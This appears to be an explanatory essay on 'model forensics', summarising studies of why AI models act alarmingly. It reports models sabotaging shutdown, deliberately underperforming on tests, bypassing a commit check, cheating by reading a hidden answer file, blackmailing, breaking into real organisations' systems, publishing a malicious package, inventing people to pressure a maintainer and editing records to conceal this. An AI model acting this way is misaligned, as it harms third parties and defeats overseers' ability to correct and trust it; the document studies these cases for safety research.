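Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and colleagues call investigating why a model did something alarming "model forensics". *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about their work, describes a hypothetical case in which a company catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that asks a person to approve destructive commands should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way around the filter.

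Their paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), tries out a method on six settings in which models do something worrying:

1. Read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts, in many runs, and list the possible reasons for the behavior.
2. Work out what each reason predicts. A lazy model, for example, should cut fewer corners when there is less work to avoid.
3. Change the prompt or the environment, rerun the model and compare the results with the predictions.
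4. Look for agreement between tests that don't share the same weaknesses, since nobody can look up the true reason.

Investigators following this method give a lot of weight to a specific prediction that comes true and little to one that fails, because a failed prediction often means the test was badly built. This is sensible in a new field, but it makes a favored explanation hard to refute. To address this, the post suggests adding a control, a case where the explanation is known to hold, to show that the test would have detected it.

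### Models that disabled their own shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a set of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three OpenAI models still did so in some runs when instructed to allow themselves to be shut down, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied.

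The models might have wanted to survive. But they also had two instructions that conflicted, because a model that let itself be shut down couldn't finish the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting, with 1,000 runs of each version. They used a stricter standard, under which the model complied only if its very next action was the command that triggered the shutdown:

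| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't mention shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt told the model to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| The prompt also gave shutdown priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model would replace this one, which would be wiped | 100% |
| The prompt didn't mention shutdown, and the message came after the task was done | 100% |

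o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. The last two versions are the most informative, because a model with a strong drive to survive should resist most when it faces being wiped, and finishing its math problems shouldn't make it any more willing to shut down.

Some of Gemini's failures were action-model errors. It sometimes issued no command because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown, so the researchers added a line telling it to keep issuing the command.

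Palisade's own clearer prompts worked less well. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite being instructed to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own setting and confirmed that they were less effective. Palisade later tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and Futurism reports that unambiguous instructions again reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that the results for most of the other models in Palisade's later work could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

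Someone commenting on Palisade's post found a prompt that nearly eliminated shutdown avoidance. It described the problems as a task with points, and awarded points for shutting down once the warning arrived. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. The commenter theorized that these models act as though a hidden grader were scoring them, as one did during training. Another commenter pointed out that the models might believe the grader exists, or might know that it doesn't and still act to please it. The new prompt would stop the sabotage in either case, so its success doesn't show whether the cause is a false belief or a goal.

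People also disagree about what the Google DeepMind result shows. One critic argued that a model which resists shutdown until someone forbids it has still worked out that being shut down would prevent it from finishing. The same reasoning applies to almost any task, and developers can't list every unwanted action in a prompt. A member of the team replied that a goal developers can override in the prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task. The experiments are good evidence against a strong drive to survive in these models, but they give no reason to expect that a model will leave an off switch alone when nobody has mentioned it.

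### The instruction that DeepSeek R1 thought it had been given

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 ten easy arithmetic questions and some documentation. According to the documentation, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and would train it to forget arithmetic instead. R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores triggered the retraining, R1 almost never scored below 50%, which shows that it could do the arithmetic.

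R1's chain of thought alternated between different interpretations of what the developers wanted, although its behavior looked like an attempt to protect its abilities. The prompt mentioned finding out whether the model could be deployed. In one run, R1 concluded from this that its task was to get deployed, and that this required answering at least five questions wrong.

The researchers tested this explanation with two separate edits. One removed the sentence about deployment, padded the documentation with neutral details and marked the passage about consequences as meant for developers. The other moved that passage into a changelog, with a note that the policy still applied but models weren't supposed to see it during testing. After such edits, R1's rate of underperformance fell to 4.2%. R1 could still read what would happen if it did well, so any incentive to fail in order to avoid retraining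 remained. The drop is therefore strong evidence of an authorization error.

A more obvious correction worked much less well. When the researchers added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability accurately, R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs. In many of these, it mentioned the new sentence but reasoned that the documentation mattered more. An investigator who had tried only this correction might have concluded that R1's goal caused the underperformance.

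The same edits reduced o3's underperformance from 31.6% to zero, but the conclusion is weaker for o3, partly because Singh and colleagues couldn't read its full chain of thought. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 also objected that, in a similar test, o3 underperformed even when the prompt didn't mention deployment. It underperformed when a high score would prevent its deployment or make it lose its knowledge, but not when the consequence was, for example, a change in EU regulation. One of the paper's authors has since called confusion a possible but far from conclusive explanation for o3's behavior.

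The critic also thought that researchers can almost always find some edit that makes bad behavior disappear, and that models will therefore often seem merely confused. This objection is serious for anyone who keeps editing until the behavior stops. It applies less to these edits, which the researchers developed on R1 and then used unchanged on o3.

### Facts and orders

Like the rule that Prasad and colleagues added to their tasks, a correction may contain an order as well as a fact. Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume that holds live data. Investigators could tell it what the volume holds, or they could forbid it to delete volumes without telling it anything about this one:

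| The agent | Given only the fact | Given only the order |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the volume holds test data, and wants to protect live data | Stops | Stops |
| Knows it holds live data, and cares only about explicit orders | Continues | Stops |
| Knows it holds live data, and cares about neither | Continues | Continues |

To tell the first two agents apart, investigators have to give them the fact without the order. This is easy when the false belief is about a database but much harder when it is about what the user wants, because telling a model what the user wants is close to giving it an order. The shutdown prompts have this problem. The edit that moved R1's documentation into a log of changes largely avoids it, because R1 could see what the developers had intended without being asked to do anything.

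### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The forensics researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, a small programming task. It had to set up an automatic check for a certain kind of coding error, then add a file and commit it (save it to the project's history). The project already contained many such errors, so the check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi went against its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. Its chain of thought included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work and that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

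Kimi might have been avoiding effort, or it might have thought that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. The researchers derived a prediction from each explanation:

- **Avoiding effort:** Kimi should bypass the check less often when there are fewer errors to fix. Its rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors.
- **A mistake about the task:** If they describe the situation to Kimi from the outside and ask what should be done, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors. It never did.

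Removing errors lowers $B$, the work that Kimi saves, and is meant to leave $p$ unchanged, but it may change $p$ too. A mistaken model could think that a user who asked for a small chore wouldn't want hundreds of repairs, and become less sure of this as the number of repairs fell. The first result therefore fits both explanations, and the case against a mistake depends mostly on the second result.

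Another of the team's experiments shows why that second result should be interpreted cautiously. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number using hints that were wrong 30% of the time, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the number. When the researchers asked it about its own run, it called its solution legitimate in 16 of 20 cases. When they presented such a run as someone else's, it never called the solution legitimate. A model's judgment of what it thinks is someone else's run may therefore differ from what it believes while it is working. Singh and colleagues take the gap as a sign that Kimi had rationalized its cheating, which would be biased reasoning.

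Even if Kimi was avoiding work, it might not have known that the user would object. To find out, the researchers let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the bypass, and a broad one, which would catch it. If Kimi had wanted to hide what it had done, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after bypassing the check, but it didn't. The researchers concluded that Kimi really was lazy, but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, meaning knowingly acting against the user's intent.

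They add that they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognized the test, failed to see which review would hide the bypass, or been willing to cut a corner but not to cover it up. The last possibility is quite ordinary, as some of the agents that Prasad and colleagues studied wrote that their method was invalid and submitted the work anyway. Concealment is good evidence that an agent knew it was doing wrong, but an agent that hides nothing may also have known.

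### Ten alarming behaviors with harmless explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which investigators found a benign reason for behavior that looked sinister:

| Model | What it did | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Made up web search results after testers planted false attacks on Anthropic in the real ones | It took the planted text for an attempt to hijack it |
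| Claude 4.5 models | Refused to help with some safety research | They may have suspected a trick to get around their safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Took aggressive steps that users wouldn't endorse | It was too eager to finish the user's task |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blackmailed people when it faced deletion | The prompt urged it to think about its own goals. Without that line, the rate fell from 86% to 18% |
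| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Took undesirable actions in tests | It took them for puzzles or for simulations without consequences |
| Several models | Disabled a shutdown | They didn't know which instruction had priority |
| Gemini models | Misbehaved in tests that they had recognized | They deliberately took the action that the test was looking for |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Broke a rule to use only one tool | It had no instructions for what to do when that tool failed |
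| Kimi K2 Thinking | Copied the answers to practice questions into a prompt that was supposed to improve a model's math | Poor judgment. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was risking this |
| DeepSeek R1 | Underperformed on a math test | It read the documentation as an instruction |

Not all of these explanations are false beliefs. Claude Mythos Preview made a goal error by putting too much weight on finishing and too little on the risk, and better information about its tools might not change that. Opus 4.1 still blackmailed people in 18% of runs after the researchers removed the line. "Benign" here means roughly that nobody found a hidden plan, but a model can still do a great deal of damage without one.

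The list shows that investigators shouldn't infer bad intent from a bad action alone. It can't show how often alarming behavior turns out to be harmless, because the post's cases were chosen because they did. Half come from the forensics researchers' own work, and three more rely on Anthropic's investigations of its own models. Most took place in artificial tests, where conflicting instructions are common. METR's catalogue of incidents has the opposite bias, since it included only cases that looked deliberate. A fair sample would include every incident a company's monitoring flagged over some period, all investigated in the same way, even those where the investigators reached no conclusion.

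### When the model suspects a test

An agent that thinks it is in a test may ignore a correction because it doesn't think anyone can get hurt. Let $r$ be the probability it assigns to the situation being real. If investigators tell it that its action will certainly cause harm, its probability of harm, $p$, rises only to $r$. With $r = 10\%$, it will go ahead as long as $C$ is less than nine times $B$, so it can look indifferent to harm when it isn't. An agent can also look as if it cares about harm when it stops only because it suspects someone is watching and wants to look good.

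Google DeepMind's researchers had a model read Gemini's chain of thought in the runs where Gemini failed to shut down at once. In 33% of these runs, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among the smaller number of failures where the prompt had warned of a shutdown. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that this is part of the puzzle. Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would "never run again", but thought the models had probably recognized the story as fiction.

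OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that just finds its surroundings artificial from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts its behavior. Only the second can game the result. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and it discovered that the company's main client was using the company's product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model behaved almost the same whether or not it mentioned a possible test. This is reassuring, but the comparison can't show how a model behaves when it suspects a test without writing that down.

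### When the chain of thought leaves out the cause

The email experiment also shows that a model's stated reasons can differ from the causes of its behavior. Kimi K2.5 warned the investors in 65% of runs. When it had to justify its edits, it cited protecting investors in every case, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%. But removing the ethical content from the company's files lowered the warning rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. Ranking the reasons by how often Kimi cited them would have given the wrong order, although Kimi did rank human rights first when the researchers made it choose.

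Testing one cause at a time can also mislead. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden barely changed how often Kimi warned the investors, from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several stronger reasons for a warning, the same move reduced the rate from 19% to 3%. An agent with both a false belief and a wrong goal could show a similar pattern, because either might be enough to sustain the behavior after investigators corrected the other.

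Reading a model's internal activations doesn't yet solve this problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds unexpected behavior in a model's answers and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case by editing the prompt and sampling new answers. They asked other AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the behavior and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but almost never the link between them.

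Most of the behaviors in that study were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools might do better on more elaborate ones. But Karvonen and colleagues argue that any claim about what a model believed needs a further check. For example, a report that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. Checking this requires an intervention test, and they warn that it is often difficult to design one that changes only the belief.

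Such a test also requires rerunning the incident. Investigators need the full record of the agent's session and a copy of its files, and they may have to simulate any outside services it contacted. The largest use of these methods on real incidents so far followed the break-ins by Claude models in 2026.

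## The Claude break-ins of 2026: was the false belief the cause?

In 2026, four Claude models gained access to the systems of real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake let them reach the internet. Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Six weeks later, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward continuing.

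These conclusions differ on whether pursuing a task can lead an agent to form false beliefs. If it can, correcting one belief may not help for long, because the agent will tend to form another like it. The same problem arises with Shah and colleagues' imaginary stock trader, which honestly believes its illegal trades are legitimate. Unlike that imaginary case, the Claude models left records that investigators could rerun.

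### The explanation of July 30

In each test, the model had to break into a target computer in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
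- An internal research model could no longer reach its assigned target, so it looked for others and broke into systems that had nothing to do with the test.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs.

Anthropic attributed all three incidents to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model in a test.) If this explanation is right, isolating the tests from the internet would fix the problem.

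Some of the evidence in the same report fits this explanation poorly. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June, had reported that the model sometimes acts recklessly and that, judging by its internal activations, it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

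The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious about a separate incident involving Mythos 5. In its August 4 *Incident Report*, AISI wrote that it couldn't yet be certain how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

### The revision of September 9

Anthropic began to change its explanation on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company still blamed poor operational security, but it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It fully revised the explanation nine days later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), admitting that it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, since its only evidence was the models' own statements.

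The assessment diagnoses biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, and describes both faults as more severe forms of behavior it had seen before. The revised explanation is less flattering to the company than the July one, which makes it more credible. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

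Some press coverage still gave the older explanation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the environment had accidentally given the model false information, "and the model believed it."

### Mistake, bias or excuse

An agent that attacks a real target while calling it simulated may be honestly mistaken. It may also have reached a false belief through biased reasoning, or be using the claim as an excuse that has no effect on what it does. These possibilities predict different results when investigators correct the belief:

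| Explanation | After signs that the target is real | After a plain statement that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Becomes less sure, and stops as the signs mount up | Stops |
| Biased reasoning | Explains the signs away and continues | Stops |
| Excuse | Continues, whatever it says about the signs | Continues |

An honest mistake is a state error, while an excuse hides a goal error. Biased reasoning involves both, because the agent acts on a false belief that its drive to finish the task helped shape.

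Finding the claim and the harm together doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Anthropic later built simulated versions of the tests, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In every one of these severely harmful runs, it had correctly said that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. A sincere belief that the targets were fake would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of saying so before every attack.

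### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run one at a time, without the rest of the conversation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly took the output as evidence of the real internet after only 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation after 72% and didn't address the question after the other 27%.

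Part of this gap may be reasonable. The copies hadn't read the prompt, which said there was no internet access, and an honest reader of that prompt would need more convincing. Suppose that $n$ outputs are each $k$ times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation. If they are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{outputs})}{P(\text{simulated} \mid \text{outputs})} = k^n \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}.$$

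If the model starts at a 1% chance that the network is real and $k$ is 2, one output raises this to only 2%. The model would still be right to call the target simulated, even though the output is evidence that the network is real. Five outputs raise the chance to 24% and ten raise it to 91%, and the run lasted about 1,880 actions.

The outputs weren't independent, though, because a careful replica of the internet would produce realistic results every time. Anthropic noted in July that hacking exercises commonly include realistic details. But each new website or service the model reached would have required a larger replica, and Mythos 5 concluded that the simulation was "very elaborate". It never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation, which Anthropic calls negligent.

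The model also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems, though an honest reader would have become more worried as the evidence grew. Anthropic paused the run at many points to ask about this. Soon after deciding to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It later jumped to about 40%, after the software had condensed the conversation into a summary for the second time. The share had fallen after the first summary, so the later jump is only weak evidence that the model's own earlier text had been sustaining the belief.

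Other answers depended on things that aren't evidence about the internet. The model ordinarily admitted possible harm in 13% of answers, but this rose to 27% when it was told that no operator would read the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it then said it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

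Anthropic then reran the model from the moment before it committed to its plan, and added signs that the network was real, such as genuine security certificates. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns without these signs and 88% with them. It took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without these signs.

These percentages measure how often the model wrote that the situation might be real, not how likely it thought that was, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the belief was only an excuse. A model that writes "this might be real" in 88% of reruns could put the chance at 3% each time. Anthropic also asked directly about effects on real people or systems, pooling reruns from this point and an earlier one. The model acknowledged such effects in 17% of cases with the added signs and 10% without, and the margins of error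 overlapped. Its behavior may have stayed the same because its belief had barely changed.

A plain statement worked much better. When one line of tool output stated that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went ahead with its original plan. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. An agent that was only making excuses would have carried on, so the belief probably affected what the model did. The break-ins best fit a state error that persisted because the model reasoned about the evidence in a biased way, together with a goal error, since the model gave too little weight to the harm it would do if it was wrong.

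### The internal research model

The research model seems to have taken the question more seriously. After its assigned target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and decided that it was in a complete replica of the internet. When copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from this period separately, they read 66% of it as a sign of the real internet, while the model had read 31% that way during the run. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because Anthropic looked only at the period when the model was debating the question. In replays of that period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

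Much later, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. But when Anthropic later reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each set of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the model tends to keep making the same choice, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

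The company then changed what the model read or wrote just before that decision:

| Change | Stood down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details edited to make the company look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning began with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning began by stating that the situation was real | 100% |
| Reasoning began by stating that the internet was simulated | 0% |

These results are good evidence that the model's actions depended on what it concluded about the target. They don't show that it would have reached the right conclusion by itself, because the researchers wrote that conclusion into its reasoning.

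Its conclusions were also biased toward continuing. When Anthropic showed it only unmistakable evidence that it was on the real internet, it never attacked those targets, but it always began searching for others that might be simulated. When asked whether it would proceed against a target it knew to be real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. However, when asked about its reasoning, it always admitted at least some bias, which Mythos 5 was much less willing to do. This was mainly a state error caused by biased reasoning.

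### Claude Opus 4.7

Asked during the attack whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time. It also said, 75% of the time, that it was authorized to access the system, because it could reach the company's site from the test network and the name matched. On average, it gave a 47% chance that the organizers had an arrangement with a real company, 27% that they had built the site for the exercise, and 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

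Adding a record of the company's long history, which made the company look more real, barely changed how often the model engaged with the real system (69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it). A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was reading pages or data. When a note from the operator forbade access, the model never engaged with the system.

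The notice is the more informative of the two changes because the operator's note gives an order as well as a fact. It points to an authorization error, a false belief that the company had agreed to take part. But the model was also somewhat reckless, because it did almost nothing to check. Only 1.5% of reruns contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or had authorized the attack, and when Anthropic asked who had granted permission, the model admitted every time that nobody had. If it really believed there was a 25% chance of attacking a bystander, going ahead made sense only if it counted the harm as less than three times the gain.

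The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine that it thought was part of the exercise. In its reasoning, the model never described the internet as simulated or questioned whether the attack was authorized. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

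| Model | State error | Authorization error | Goal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Yes, sustained by biased reasoning | Only as a result of the state error | Yes, too little weight on possible harm |
| Internal research model | Yes, sustained by biased reasoning | It took strangers' systems for other contestants' targets | Some, because it kept looking for ways to continue |
| Opus 4.7 | Little, since it knew the company was real | Yes | Some, because it didn't check |
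| Early Opus 4.6 | It took a stranger's machine for part of the exercise | Yes | Weaker evidence, since it tried to give up |

### A reminder and a way out

Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5, in a user message, that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it should not interact with any others. When the reminder came immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. With one turn of its own activity in between, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The other two models that Anthropic studied closely showed the same pattern.

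A missing fact can't easily explain this decline, because the model could still read the reminder three turns later. Anthropic suspects momentum, meaning that the model continues mainly because it has already started. The test may exaggerate the effect, though. The turns after the reminder presumably came from the original run, so the model was reading a record in which it had apparently seen the reminder and ignored it.

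Anthropic added an option to the research model's instructions, rather than a fact. The model could now end the task without penalty if it could justify doing so because the environment had failed. When reruns started from the point where it found its target gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns.

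So the model wasn't determined to finish no matter what. It may have harmed strangers partly because it saw no acceptable way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 also seems to have seen no acceptable way to stop when its command failed. This doesn't excuse either model, since both could have simply taken no further action. But it shows that a harmful action can depend on what else the agent thinks it is allowed to do, even if its beliefs about the target stay the same.

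### Reading the models' activations

Since the models' statements were in doubt, Anthropic also looked at their activations. One tool describes in plain English what a set of activations represents. Of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions for 44 indicated that the environment was real. Another tool detected activity linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often where the model described the environment as simulated (11.6% of positions in the text) than elsewhere (8.2%).

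The descriptions sometimes suggested rationalization too. When Mythos 5 told Anthropic that its actions were harmless, 4% of its answers consistently produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these descriptions may only summarize the text, since in those answers the model was arguing that its situation was simulated.

Anthropic found no reliable signal of this kind in answers where the research model accepted that its targets were real and chose to stop, but the benign reading also predicts this, because those answers contain no argument for continuing. The tool can also produce false information. Anthropic treats these results as weak support for its other evidence, and found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

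### An incident with deliberate internet access

Mythos 5 behaved similarly at AISI without the setup mistake. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access to measure their capabilities. Ten of its 122 runs of one challenge included unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 23, 2026), nine of the ten were runs of Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

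In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. An error in the task instructions made the challenge seem unsolvable within the rules. AISI doesn't think this error fully explains the behavior, since the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

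When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Such concealment is weaker evidence of knowing wrongdoing than usual, because the agent was hiding from its target, and deceiving the target would be expected in an exercise. In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was deceiving "personas".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief was the cause. They restarted the run from just before the model submitted its code, after adding up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of its earlier work. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The researchers let the model continue with simulated tools in some reruns and asked it about the maintainer in others.

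After about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16 edits, it still attacked in every rerun. With all 16 edits and an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 reruns.

An agent that knows its target is real and cares only about explicit orders would behave this way, so these results look more like a goal error than anything in Anthropic's September assessment does. But a model can know something when asked and not use it while working. Across the models Järviniemi and colleagues tested, only 11 to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

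Anthropic's reruns of the same incident suggest that information about real people affects the model's behavior more before an attack begins than after. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. AISI's reruns began after the model had made its plan, which may be why facts about the maintainer had so little effect.

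Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 made more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones. If the errors were unbiased, some should have favored the opposite conclusion. However, the investigators knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have missed invalid arguments for that conclusion.

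They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or less. The models' reasons for holding back are evidence about their goals. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Newer Claude models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, which might account for some of their restraint.

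AISI and Anthropic shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement on biased reasoning is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated independently. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

### Where the bias might come from

If training rewards biased reasoning, the false belief would be a product of training, as with Shah and colleagues' stock trader. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos 5's training. In 3.4% of early episodes and 2.0% of late ones, the model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it, for example by reasoning that the tests wouldn't check. If training rewarded this reasoning, it should have become more common, so Anthropic concludes that its training doesn't seem to encourage it directly. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, but it couldn't identify a root cause.

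Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment doesn't require a known cause in training. A tendency to favor whichever conclusion lets the task continue could count as one of their "intrinsic reasons" for harm, even if the model is unaware of the tendency. By that standard, Mythos 5 was misaligned, though it may have believed what it wrote. The false statement in the prompt was Anthropic's mistake.

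Such a tendency should also show up outside hacking tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 9, 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Bot Mutiny reports that in one such case, a model sent police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and their effects minimal.

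According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the tasks included web searches, scientific analysis and form filling. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that when the model couldn't finish the task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that gets around a fee has presumably noticed the fee, so a state error is an unlikely explanation, although the model may have thought the workaround was acceptable. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of these cases, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.
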